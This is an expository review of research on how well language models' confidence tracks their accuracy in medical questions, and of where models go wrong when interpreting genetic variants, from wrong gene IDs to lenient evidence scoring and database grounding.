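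A second method uses token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, software can read the probabilities of the letters A to D at the point where the model answers, then rescale them to add up to 1. The method works less well for free text, and some companies don't give access to the probabilities.

A third method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how often the answers agree. If 18 of 20 answers match, the confidence is 90%. Matches are easy to count when the answers are multiple-choice letters. Counting them is hard when the answers are sentences, because different wordings can mean the same thing, as in "It lies in PTEN" and "The gene is PTEN".

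Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, trace the idea to work by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues in 2024. If p is the share of answers in each group, then

Semantic entropy = −sum over groups of p × ln p

Suppose an auditor asks a model ten times which gene a variant lies in, and six answers mean PTEN, three mean LRRK2 and one means BRCA1. The entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant PTEN, and 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, if each named a different gene.

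### Repeated errors look certain

The main weakness of every method based on agreement is that consistent errors score well. If the variant is really in LRRK2, a model that answers PTEN ten times out of ten is wrong every time but still gets the best possible score, zero. Repeated sampling can expose an answer the model picked more or less by chance, but not one it produces reliably because of something in its training.

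Confident errors are common on medical images. Byun and colleagues tested eight vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on questions about X-rays and other scans. They sampled 20 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the level of agreement as a measure of confidence. The models' average confidence was 19 to 34 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the largest models, had an average confidence of 95% and was right 65% of the time. The smallest version of the same model had 86% confidence and 56% accuracy, so the larger version was more accurate but about equally overconfident.

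Agreement works better on written exam questions, but it still misses errors. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer each question separately, each in the role of a different specialist. The copies then read a joint summary of their analyses and voted again. The researchers tested three open models on 1,272 US medical licensing exam questions from MedQA. Even when all three copies agreed before and after reading the summary, the final answer was wrong 6% to 19% of the time, depending on the model.

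Letting the copies consult each other made their agreement less informative. Across this exam and a Vietnamese one, the AUROC of agreement was 0.62 to 0.69 before the consultation and 0.54 to 0.57 after it. When one copy was right and the other two shared a wrong answer, the dissenter switched to the wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. A system that reports only the final vote would show these questions as unanimous, just like those on which the copies agreed from the start. On the US exam, answers that began as a two-to-one split and ended unanimous were right only 58% to 63% of the time.

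### Stated confidence on written medical questions

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested the confidence percentages that five models stated on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, they added increasingly strong warnings that clinical details might be missing. In the other, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". In the table, a confident error is a wrong answer to which the model gave more than 80% confidence.

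| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confident errors | Chose "insufficient", correct option removed | Mean confidence, option removed | Confident errors, option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
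| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest of the five models and differed from the others. On the ordinary questions, it was confident in about a fifth of its wrong answers, compared with five-sixths for GPT-4o and nearly all for Mistral.

The warnings barely changed GPT-5's accuracy, which stayed between 82% and 84%, or its confidence, which stayed at about 80%. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy fell as uncertainty increased, but the results table shows no such trend. Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat the steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty. However, the warnings did not change the clinical details of any question, and the models were about as accurate with the warnings as without them, so a well-calibrated model should not have lowered its confidence much.

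Removing the correct option is a more demanding test, and all five models usually chose one of the remaining wrong answers. Which model looks safer depends on how a clinic uses the output. A clinic that accepted every answer would get fewer errors from GPT-4o, which abstained twice as often as GPT-5. If the clinic accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, it would get far fewer errors from GPT-5, because most of GPT-5's wrong answers fell below that cutoff. The cutoff would probably also exclude many of GPT-5's right answers, since its average confidence on ordinary questions was only 81%.

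The label on the new option also makes the result harder to interpret. The questions still contained all their clinical details, so a model could work out the right diagnosis and then find no option that said "none of these". Some of the errors may therefore have occurred because models avoided a badly worded option.

In this experiment, two confidence scores from the same model could also differ widely. With the correct option removed, LLaMA's stated confidence averaged 97%, but the average token probability of its chosen letter was 28%, close to the 25% expected from a random pick among four options. A clinic could have detected LLaMA's uncertainty from the token probabilities, but not from the stated percentages. GPT-4o's two scores were close, at 86% and 88%, so checking the token probabilities would not have helped.

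### Good on average, wrong in one kind of case

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, varied the evidence across 45 invented patients whose memory problems pointed to Alzheimer-type disease or to depression. The evidence ranged from strong for one diagnosis, through evenly balanced, to strong for the other. It was also clear, conflicting or incomplete. Nazzal tested GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on each patient with three versions of the prompt, for a total of 135 trials.

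In the 108 trials with a correct diagnosis, the model was right 93.5% of the time with an average confidence of 78.4%, so overall it was underconfident. Its AUROC was 0.876. Confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell by about five points when information was missing, but conflicting evidence had almost no effect on it.

The model did worst on patients with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type disease and some signs of depression. Its accuracy on them was 44.4%, while its average confidence was 72.8%. These figures come from only nine trials, with three patients shown three times each, so one unusual patient could account for much of the gap. The encouraging AUROC is also uncertain because the model made only seven errors in 108 trials (93.5% accuracy), and five of them were in this group.

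Even here, confidence was somewhat useful. The five wrong answers averaged 70% confidence, well below the 85% the model gave when the evidence was strong and clear. Sending every answer below 75% confidence to a doctor would probably have caught most of these errors. It would also have sent many right answers for review, such as those for patients with moderate but incomplete evidence of depression, where the model was always right but averaged 71% confidence.

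Stated confidence was not reliably more informative in newer or larger models. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.919 for GPT-5 but 0.644 for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5.5 diagnosed every patient correctly, so there were no errors against which to test its confidence. Its average confidence was 78.6%, so a strict cutoff would have referred patients it had diagnosed correctly.

### Confidence in its own answers

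A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Chat software labels each piece of text as coming from the user or the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer to a general knowledge question under one label or the other and asked six open models how likely it was to be correct.

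Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher under the model's own label. The difference was 27 points when the models chose from phrases between "very low" and "very high", and 16 points in the probability they gave the token "true" when asked whether the answer was correct. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, by 8 to 22 points depending on the method.

The researchers suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This lowered the calibration error for all six models, but the design favored any change that lowered confidence, because the researchers asked about all four options for each question and three-quarters of the answers were therefore wrong. The models' confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 198% to 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they were presented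 as the user's. Relabeling therefore makes a model less overconfident, but this experiment doesn't show that it helps a doctor find the wrong answers.

Xu and colleagues asked a model how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, then used a separate prompt to ask for the answers. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 0.485 to 0.161. On high school biology, which was easy for the model, the error rose slightly. A clinic could use an estimate for ten questions to recognize that a topic is too hard for the model, but not to identify which of the ten answers is wrong.

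### Recalibration and training

If a model is consistently overconfident, developers can recalibrate its stated confidence using questions with known answers. For example, if answers given with 95% confidence are correct only 60% of the time, developers can lower 95% to 60%. Byun and colleagues applied a recalibration method called Platt scaling to the percentages stated by medium-sized vision-language models, which reduced the calibration error on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042.

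Platt scaling did not change the AUROC, because it moves every score along the same rising curve and so keeps the answers in the same order. Doctors would see confidence scores that better matched the model's accuracy, but a referral rule based on those scores could do no better than before. To change the order, Byun and colleagues added a second signal, a hallucination score meant to measure whether the answer depended on the image. This raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average, and by 0.07 on open-ended questions.

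Training can change the order too. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) had two small vision-language models answer each training question ten times. They used the share of right answers as the target for stated confidence. They repeated this with a black square in place of the image and with different wrong options. The training penalized a model if its confidence did not fall as much as its accuracy when the black square replaced the image.

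Results for one of the models, MedGemma-4B, show why calibration error can mislead. On a test set similar to its training data, training worsened the model's calibration error from 0.146 to 0.184 but raised its AUROC from 0.628 to 0.926. A rival method that only changed the prompt achieved a calibration error of 0.050 by keeping most scores near the model's average accuracy, but its AUROC was only 0.693. A clinic that chose between them by calibration error would have picked the prompting method, which was much worse at finding mistakes.

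On MedXpertQA, a much harder set on which the models were right about a fifth of the time, every method had an AUROC close to 0.5. Training cut MedGemma's calibration error there from 0.656 to 0.184 by making the model less confident on hard questions in general, but its confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. *CARE* (2026) reports that another training method improved both accuracy and calibration on three sets of medical image questions.

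In *From Answers to Arguments*, Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three stages to diagnose written cases. It learned to list the facts and possible diagnoses, then to argue for and against those diagnoses, and finally to give a diagnosis with low, medium or high confidence. They compared it with a version trained on the same finished examples in a single stage. Each version diagnosed 50 cases five times.

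| Confidence | Single-stage training: share of outputs | Accuracy | Three-stage training: share of outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32.8% | 28.5% | 44.4% | 14.3% |
| Medium | 40.4% | 33.4% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| High | 26.8% | 35.2% | 17.2% | 82.2% |

High-confidence errors fell from 17.4% of all outputs (about 43 of 250) to 3.1% (about 8). Part of the drop came from using the "high" label less often, but without a more accurate label, that would have lowered the figure only to about 11%. The rest came from better separation of correct answers from wrong ones. The comparison is small, though, and does not include the model before training. Accepting only high-confidence answers would still leave doctors to handle 83% of the outputs, and about one in six of the accepted diagnoses would be wrong.

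### Sending low-confidence answers to a human

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested a referral rule on brain scans. Eight open vision-language models judged whether each of 3,888 single images showed a tumor or other gross abnormality. Of the images, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and the rest came from healthy volunteers. The researchers then tried every possible cutoff for referral.

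For the glioma patients, no confidence cutoff lowered any model's error rate on accepted answers to 5% or less. At an error rate of 10%, a cutoff could keep Gemma-4-12B's answers for 24.4% of the images, and each other model's answers for at most 2.5%. The researchers chose these cutoffs after seeing the results, so a clinic that had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

Gemma's confidence hardly depended on whether its answer was right. It averaged 97% when the model reported an abnormality and 90.5% when it reported none, for right and wrong answers alike. Testing only on healthy volunteers could also have hidden dangerous errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rarely raised a false alarm in that group and would have met a 20% error target with no referrals, but it missed 96% of the abnormal images from the glioma patients. The task was difficult because the models saw one image at a time and the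 reference answers counted surgical cavities and some effects of radiation as abnormal.

If a model's stated confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, and here it barely did, the accepted answers are about as likely to be wrong as the referred ones. Referral then reduces errors only because fewer answers are used, so a clinic that needs a low error rate has to check every answer or find another way to identify the ones likely to be wrong.

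Evidence from written questions is more favorable and suggests that confidence is useful on average but fails in particular kinds of case. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-32B was wrong on about 17% of the US exam questions. Referring the fifth of answers with the least agreement before consultation lowered the error rate among the rest to 10.2%, while using agreement after consultation lowered it only to 15.5%. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) also found that higher cutoffs made the accepted prescriptions more accurate but reduced their number.

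An acceptable average error rate can hide a group of patients, such as Nazzal's patients with signs of both Alzheimer-type disease and depression, for whom the model is wrong half the time at ordinary confidence. A clinic that relies on this reading therefore has to measure the errors among accepted answers separately for each kind of case, using its own patients, and refer the kinds with the highest error rates, whatever the model's confidence. Nazzal's three patients are too few to prove that this particular weakness exists. The failure on MedXpertQA is better evidence that confidence can stop being a useful guide to errors on the hardest questions.

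*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) used a separate verification layer, rather than the model's own stated confidence, to decide which outputs to accept. It accepted 72.3% of them, and 84.4% of those were right, compared with 71.5% when the system accepted everything. Of the wrong outputs, the layer accepted about 564 and sent about 861 to review.

Patients benefit only if the reviewer corrects those 861 errors. The orthopedic paper assumes, for illustration, that reviewers correct 70% of them, but it did not test that assumption with clinicians. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model.

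## Where does a model go wrong when it interprets a variant unaided?

By February 2026, leading language models rarely missed an exam question in genetics. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 on the same 100 multiple-choice questions in English and Turkish. The models got 97.7% of the answers right. They did about equally well on 50 questions from a published book and 50 new ones, so memorized answers probably don't explain the score.

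A laboratory has to identify the variant and the patient's symptoms, find the evidence, decide which criteria it meets, and combine those criteria into a class, whereas an exam question supplies the facts and four options. Tests have found that models make errors at every one of these steps, though most of the tests used models from 2023 to early 2025.

### Wrong identifiers and missing genes

When asked about rs34637584, GPT-4o failed at the first step by naming the wrong gene. Models make similar mistakes with symptoms. Geneticists record symptoms using the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary of more than 18,000 terms, each with its own ID. Diagnostic software uses these terms to search for matching diseases.

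Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, asked GPT-4o for the most obvious HPO terms, with their IDs, in 27 images of patients with rare diseases, and told it to leave out any term it could not judge. GPT-4o produced 117 terms, of which 67 (57.3%) had the wrong ID and 40 (34.2%) did not exist. An invented term has no correct ID, so the 40 are presumably among the 67, which would leave 27 wrong IDs among the 77 real terms. Two versions of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, did worse. The smaller one got 62 of 63 IDs wrong and the larger one 46 of 56.

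Zhong and colleagues consider a wrong ID fairly harmless if the name is right, and expect software to reject a term that doesn't exist. This is reasonable if the doctor enters the name, but if they paste in a wrong ID that belongs to another real term, the software will search for a symptom the patient doesn't have and give no warning.

The suggestions still helped junior physicians who looked the terms up. Those who saw GPT-4o's terms and then searched the HPO website described 67.4% of the images correctly, compared with 20.4% for those who only searched. Looking up a term exposes a wrong ID, but it doesn't reveal a symptom that the model left out. GPT-4o failed to mention the patient's extra fingers or toes in an image of Bardet-Biedl syndrome, and only four of ten physicians described that image correctly with its terms, compared with six of ten without them.

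Models also make errors when copying gene names from a list. Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues (2025), in *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*, asked GPT-4 (a November 2023 version) to rank 5 to 100 genes by how well they explained a patient's symptoms. One gene in each list was the known cause. The researchers tried a short prompt and a detailed one that included a sample answer and explicitly told the model to rank only the genes supplied. The table shows the share of ranked lists that omitted or added at least one gene.

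| Source of the cases | Lists | Left out, short prompt | Added, short prompt | Left out, detailed prompt | Added, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPCards | 250 | 42.0% | 0.8% | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| ClinVar | 500 | 15.4% | 1.6% | 25.0% | 2.8% |
| PAVS (Saudi patients) | 2,500 | 14.5% | 1.8% | 24.7% | 3.7% |

The detailed prompt reduced omissions on one dataset but increased them on the other two. It also made additions more common on all three, despite the instruction. With the same prompt, the older GPT-3.5 added genes to 30.4% of its lists. An omission is the more dangerous error, because the missing gene may be the one that causes the disease and nothing in the answer shows that it is missing. It is also one of the easiest errors to catch, since a few lines of code can compare the model's list with the original.

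Models make more errors about genes that few people have studied. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on questions drawn from public gene databases. The models were much less accurate on provisional genes, which appear in few publications and have names such as "LOC" followed by a number. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that models do worst on facts that appear rarely in the training text. Huang and colleagues add that well-studied genes often have meaningful names, which can help a model guess part of the answer.

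Even the best models in this test did poorly on basic facts. On questions about a gene's chromosomal location, GPT-5 scored 53.5%, GPT-4o 56.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 38.1%. Some genes had no entry in the databases, so the correct choice for them was "no right answer". Larger and newer models generally chose this option more often, although GPT-4o did so more reliably than the other top models. Training on medical text did not solve the problem, since MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, scored 41.3% overall, while Gemma 3 27B, a general model of the same size, scored 47.8%.

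### Invented evidence

Once a model has the right gene, it still has to recall what researchers have found about it. Kafkas and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the genes of 32 families with undiagnosed diseases at a hospital in Riyadh, and experts graded its explanations for the five top-ranked genes. The explanations averaged 3.8 out of 5 for truthfulness but only 2.1 for relevance to the patient's symptoms. Many were correct but gave no reason to suspect the gene.

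The false statements were often true of a related gene. GPT-4 attributed one patient's symptoms to "TOR3A syndrome", which does not exist, although the related gene TOR1A does cause a movement disorder. The model also linked MYH4 to deafness, a known effect of MYH14. In another family's case, it stated that the gene SMPD3 is associated with Legg-Perthes disease, a childhood hip disorder, but the experts found no such link. Errors like these are hard to notice because the disease, the symptoms and the gene family all fit together. Only a search for the exact gene and disease shows that the evidence is missing.

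A model that has the relevant paper in its prompt doesn't need to recall the evidence, but it must find the variant in the text. The paper may identify the variant by an rsID, a DNA change, a protein change or an older name that no database lists. In *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, Saadat and Fellay (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (2024) and o4-mini (April 2025) on 466 pairs, each consisting of a variant and a paper that ClinGen's experts had cited for it. The models were given the variant's standard names but could not match it to the paper in 26% to 30% of cases. The prompt allowed them to answer "not clear", which is much safer than attributing an experiment on one variant to another.

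### Deciding whether a criterion is met

CGBENCH tests whether a model can apply the criteria to a paper as an expert would. Queen and colleagues built it from the published decisions and explanations of ClinGen's curators. They tested eight models released between May 2024 and April 2025. The prompt contained the full text of the paper but not its figures or supplementary files. For the two tasks about variants, it also contained the relevant expert panel's version of the criteria.

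| Task | What the model must do | Cases tested |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scoring | Choose the evidence code that the paper supports for a variant | 205 |
| Evidence verification | Decide whether the paper meets a given code | 242 |
| Evidence extraction | Find the experiments that link a gene to a disease, and score their strength | 336 |

In evidence scoring, the models usually got the direction of the evidence right but not the detailed code. Precision is the share of a model's chosen codes that the experts had also recorded, over five attempts. For the first letter alone, pathogenic or benign, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.861. For the full code, such as PS3, the best result was 0.420, from o4-mini. Adding 20 examples of expert decisions to GPT-4o's prompt raised its precision to 0.482. Both full-code results are far better than random choice (0.038), but more than half of the codes were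 wrong.

In evidence verification, GPT-4o erred toward calling codes met. Experts judged 43% of the 242 codes met, while GPT-4o called 66% of them met. It correctly accepted about 84 of the 105 met codes, but it also accepted about 76 of the 137 unmet ones. It therefore recognized fewer than half of the unmet codes (a true negative rate of 0.443). When it said that a paper met a criterion, the experts agreed only slightly more than half the time.

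The benchmark's main score for this task, F1, partly hides the problem. It combines precision with the share of met codes that the model finds, and does not count unmet codes that the model correctly rejects. GPT-4o had the highest F1, at 0.634, but a program that answered "met" every time would score about 0.605, higher than five of the eight models. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.604 but the best true negative rate, at 0.602, and would have wrongly accepted about 55 codes, compared with 76 for GPT-4o. A laboratory that wanted to avoid false pathogenic findings would have done better with GPT-4o-mini.

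The same pattern appeared in evidence extraction. The experts had recorded an average of 1.3 pieces of evidence per paper, while the models reported 2.3 to 3.4. GPT-4o's categories had the highest precision, at 0.493. o4-mini was the best at judging whether an experiment deserved a score above, below or equal to the default, agreeing with the experts 44.5% of the time.

One likely reason for this leniency is that scientific papers argue for their conclusions. A paper that reports damage to a protein will state this clearly in its abstract, but it often doesn't mention the reasons to reject the evidence, such as too few control variants or an unvalidated test. A model that follows the text closely will therefore tend to accept the claim.

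Saadat and Fellay's results fit this explanation. They asked only about laboratory experiments that experts had accepted as PS3 (damage) or BS3 (no damage). On this easier question, o4-mini was right 96% of the time, although it had been close to chance in evidence verification. The model could apparently identify what an experiment found, but not whether the experiment was good enough to count as evidence.

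When experts had recorded benign evidence (BS3), GPT-4o-mini answered pathogenic (PS3) in 63% of the cases it decided, compared with 17% for o4-mini. GPT-4o-mini's overall F1 was still 0.96 because benign experiments were rare in the test. The stronger model, o4-mini, declined to decide in 8.4% of cases, while GPT-4o-mini did so in only 0.6%. Both models were poor at grading the strength of the evidence. They chose the right level, out of four from supporting to very strong, only about 35% of the time.

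### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can choose the right code and still misread the paper. When a model's code was correct, Queen and colleagues had another language model compare its explanation with the curators'. GPT-4o's explanations matched in only 48.6% of these cases. With 30 examples in the prompt, 70.4% matched, perhaps because GPT-4o had learned to write in the curators' style. The true rates are probably lower, since the judging model often counted explanations as matching when a human reviewer had not.

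Another experiment replaced the paper with only its catalog number. GPT-4o's precision on the first letter of the code hardly changed, falling from 0.861 to 0.841, and o4-mini's rose from 0.743 to 0.876. Even with the number of a randomly chosen paper, o4-mini scored 0.851. It evidently needed no evidence from the paper to predict whether the experts had chosen a pathogenic or benign code, either because of what it had learned about the variant or because most of the codes were pathogenic. Without the text, o4-mini's precision on the full code dropped from 0.420 to 0.238. An audit that checks only whether a model answers "pathogenic" or "benign" may therefore reveal very little about whether it read the paper.

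*VariantBench* (Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues, 2025) scored how three models justified their interpretations of 100 variants. The models were given the numbers a laboratory would use, such as how common each variant is and how damaging computer programs predict it to be. For each variant, they had to say whether it met each of five criteria, explain why, and choose a class. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash cited the relevant number in more than 95% of their explanations, but Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, did so in only about 42% and often gave generic reasons.

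This check catches explanations with no evidence behind them, but it is easy to pass. Basharat and colleagues acknowledge that a model can repeat a number without using it in the decision. The check can also reject a sound explanation that calls a variant "extremely rare" without giving the frequency.

### Combining the criteria

The models in VariantBench were much better at judging single criteria than at choosing a class. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.88 across the criteria. Gemini chose the right class about half the time, and Claude 3 Opus did so about 21% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes.

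Most wrong answers were "uncertain significance", the opposite of the leniency in CGBENCH. This was partly because the models had to recall some of the evidence. For example, the criterion PS1 applies if a known pathogenic variant causes the same change in the protein. Without a database entry in the prompt, all three models had an F1 close to zero on PS1. When the researchers added a line stating whether ClinVar held such a variant, Gemini and GPT-4o scored about 1.00, but they only had to copy the answer from the prompt. The two benchmarks suggest that models too readily accept a paper's argument that a variant is damaging, but are overly cautious when the prompt lacks the decisive fact.

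Some of the answers that VariantBench marks wrong may be correct. When given explicit PS1 evidence, GPT-4o classified about 80% of the variants labelled "pathogenic" as likely pathogenic. But the benchmark covers only three criteria that count toward disease, one strong (PS1), one moderate (PM2) and one supporting (PP3). Under the 2015 rules, even all three together make a variant only likely pathogenic. No variant in the test could properly be labelled "pathogenic", so GPT-4o's answers may fit the published rules better than the reference answers do. Its errors on the likely pathogenic variants are harder to defend, because it called about 72.5% of them uncertain although they met all three criteria.

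The models also did badly on BS1, which covers variants too common for the disease in question, with F1 scores of 0.31 or less. The benchmark used a cutoff frequency of one in 10,000, which the models were not given.

A worked example shows how much one wrong criterion can matter. Many laboratories use a points version of the 2015 rules. Evidence that a variant causes disease adds 1 point if it is supporting, 2 if moderate, 4 if strong and 8 if very strong, and benign evidence subtracts the same amounts. A variant with a total of 0 to 5 is a VUS, 6 to 9 is likely pathogenic, and 10 or more is pathogenic. Suppose a variant is very rare (PM2) and computer programs predict that it is damaging (PP3). A paper also describes a laboratory experiment, but the test was never validated, so PS3 is not met.

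| Criterion | Expert | Model that accepts the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| PM2, moderate | 2 | 2 |
| PP3, supporting | 1 | 1 |
| PS3, strong | Not met, 0 | Met, 4 |
| Total | 3 | 7 |
| Class | Uncertain significance | Likely pathogenic |

A single mistake moves the variant from a class that doctors usually don't act on to one that can lead to surveillance, tests for relatives or a change of treatment. Counting PM2 as only supporting evidence, as ClinGen advises, would not prevent this, because the total would still be 6.

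Getting the strength wrong can have the same effect. If the experiment deserved PS3 at only the supporting or moderate level, the correct total would be 4 or 5, which leaves the variant uncertain, while "strong" makes it likely pathogenic. Saadat and Fellay's models got this judgment right only about 35% of the time. Confusing BS3 with PS3 causes an even larger error. A strong benign result would bring the total to −1, which is likely benign, so a model that counts it as strong pathogenic evidence is off by eight points.

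The risk grows with the number of criteria. If GPT-4o recognized each unmet criterion with a probability of 0.443, and its errors were independent, it would correctly reject three in a row about 9% of the time. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for routine work, since many criteria are plainly irrelevant to a given variant and CGBENCH contains only those a curator thought worth recording. But an error rate that looks tolerable for one criterion can still make the final classification unreliable.

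### Comparison with rare-disease software

Doctors already have programs that suggest genetic diagnoses, so a language model has to improve on them to be worth using. One of these programs, Exomiser, compares a patient's HPO terms with databases of known diseases. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) compared Exomiser with seven language models on 5,213 published case reports covering 378 genetic diseases. The models received each patient's sex, age and symptoms as text, while Exomiser received the HPO terms. None of them received genetic data.

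| Correct diagnosis | Exomiser | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| In the top 3 | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| In the top 10 | 58.5% | 36.8% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was the best of the seven models. The medical models did worse than all the general ones, and the best medical model, Meditron3-70B, ranked the right diagnosis first in 19% of cases. The scoring was lenient toward the language models in one respect, because it accepted the general name of a disease even if the case report gave a specific genetic subtype. The 2026 version of the study in the *European Journal of Human Genetics* has the same main result, and the models were more than a year old by the time it appeared.

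The comparison may have favored Exomiser. The consortium that ran the study also developed the program, and expressed the cases in the vocabulary that Exomiser uses. The databases it searches draw on published case reports, so some of the cases may have contributed to the disease descriptions it matched them against. The language models could have seen the reports in training too, but they had no organized table of diseases to consult.

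Kafkas and colleagues found a smaller gap between GPT-4 and an earlier version of Exomiser. With 25 candidate genes from Saudi patients, GPT-4 ranked the correct gene first in 77.8% of cases and Exomiser in 65.6%. With 100 candidates from ClinVar, Exomiser ranked it first in 82% and GPT-4 in 70%. The difference between the two studies probably comes mostly from the task. GPT-4 had to choose from a list of genes, whereas the models in the larger study had to name the disease themselves. Laboratories usually have such a list from sequencing, but they also have the variants, which Exomiser can use and neither comparison included. Exomiser ranked the correct gene first in 82.6% of 4,877 solved cases from a British sequencing project when it was given the genetic data.

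### Results for newer models

Newer models have improved on some of these tasks. *Open-Source vs Proprietary GPT Models for Cancer Variant Interpretation* (Lin, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 10,506 variants from tumor reports. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had an accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o. *Your LLM Got the Variant Right*, a developer's blog post by Odimayo, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with expert consensus on 60% of variants. Complete systems may do much better than a model alone. The summary of *AI-CURA, an automated LLM workflow for high-accuracy genetic variant classification* describes its results as on par with human experts.

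The most detailed test of models from mid-2026 measures a broader skill. In *VariantBench*, a benchmark from the company LatchBio that is unrelated to the earlier one of the same name, Bhowmick, Rahmatpour and colleagues gave models real sequencing files and a computer with analysis software. The 118 tasks range from finding variants in raw data to judging whether they cause disease. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did best, each passing 42.1% of its attempts. On the six tasks about diagnosis and pathogenicity, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 67% of its attempts in its best setup, and the average for all models was 33%.

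In one task the model had to decide whether a stretch of repeated DNA in the gene RFC1 was long enough and of the right type to cause disease. The correct answer was that neither of the person's two copies was pathogenic. Bhowmick and colleagues read the models' work and found that the models ran standard analyses well but often failed to look at the data and adjust. For instance, the models knew that a common sequencing method has trouble with repeats rich in the letter G, yet only GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 ever passed the task that depended on it. The newer models that failed had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it, whereas GPT-4o got rs34637584 wrong because it lacked the fact or could not retrieve it.

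Their failures were also consistent across three attempts at each task. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all three attempts on 38 tasks and failed all three on 59, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed all three on 40 and failed all three on 57. Running the same model again would therefore have exposed only a minority of the errors. Checking its answers against a different model's may not help much either. In the exam study by Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues, only five questions drew more than one wrong answer, and on each of them every model that erred chose the same wrong option.

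## Do databases and retrieved papers remove the errors in variant interpretation?

Databases remove many errors in variant interpretation. Grounding means supplying records or documents and asking the model to answer from them. Its main benefit is that a model with the right record in its prompt can copy the gene's name instead of recalling it, so it rarely puts a variant in the wrong gene. Grounding helps much less when the model has to judge whether a paper's evidence is good enough. A supplied record can also be out of date or describe a different variant.

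### From a variant's name to a grounded answer

ChatTogoVar, which Mitsuhashi and colleagues built around GPT-4o, works like many grounded systems. Suppose a user asks about rs34637584, the Parkinson variant that GPT-4o alone placed in PTEN. The software then takes four steps:

1. It finds the variant's name in the question. If the name is in HGVS notation, it converts it to a position and a pair of DNA letters in the genome version GRCh38, so that different names for one variant lead to the same record.
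2. It looks up the variant in TogoVar, a Japanese database of more than 800 million variants.
3. It pastes the record into the prompt. The record gives the gene, the ClinVar classification, how common the variant is and what several computer programs predict about it.
4. GPT-4o writes an answer with links to its sources.

When given the record, GPT-4o named the right disease and cited the right ClinVar entry. Its answers can still contain recalled facts, because its instructions are to use its own knowledge where the record is insufficient and to say when it does so. If the software finds no variant name in a question, it sends GPT-4o the question without a record.

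On the 150 questions graded by healthcare professionals, the record raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 2.35 to 7.94 out of 10. ChatTogoVar gave the best answer to 135 of them. VarChat, the third system tested, averaged 5.16, but it was a weak comparison because it returns the same summary of a variant whatever the question.

Du, Nagy and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Grounding*, had GPT-4o summarize 50 variants, once after searching the web and once with files from CATT, a tool that combines ClinVar, ClinGen and GenCC (a database of links between genes and diseases). A genetics expert scored the summaries from 1 to 5 for accuracy and completeness. Average accuracy was 4.76 with the database files and 4.02 with web search, and average completeness was 4.94 with the files and 4.10 with web search.

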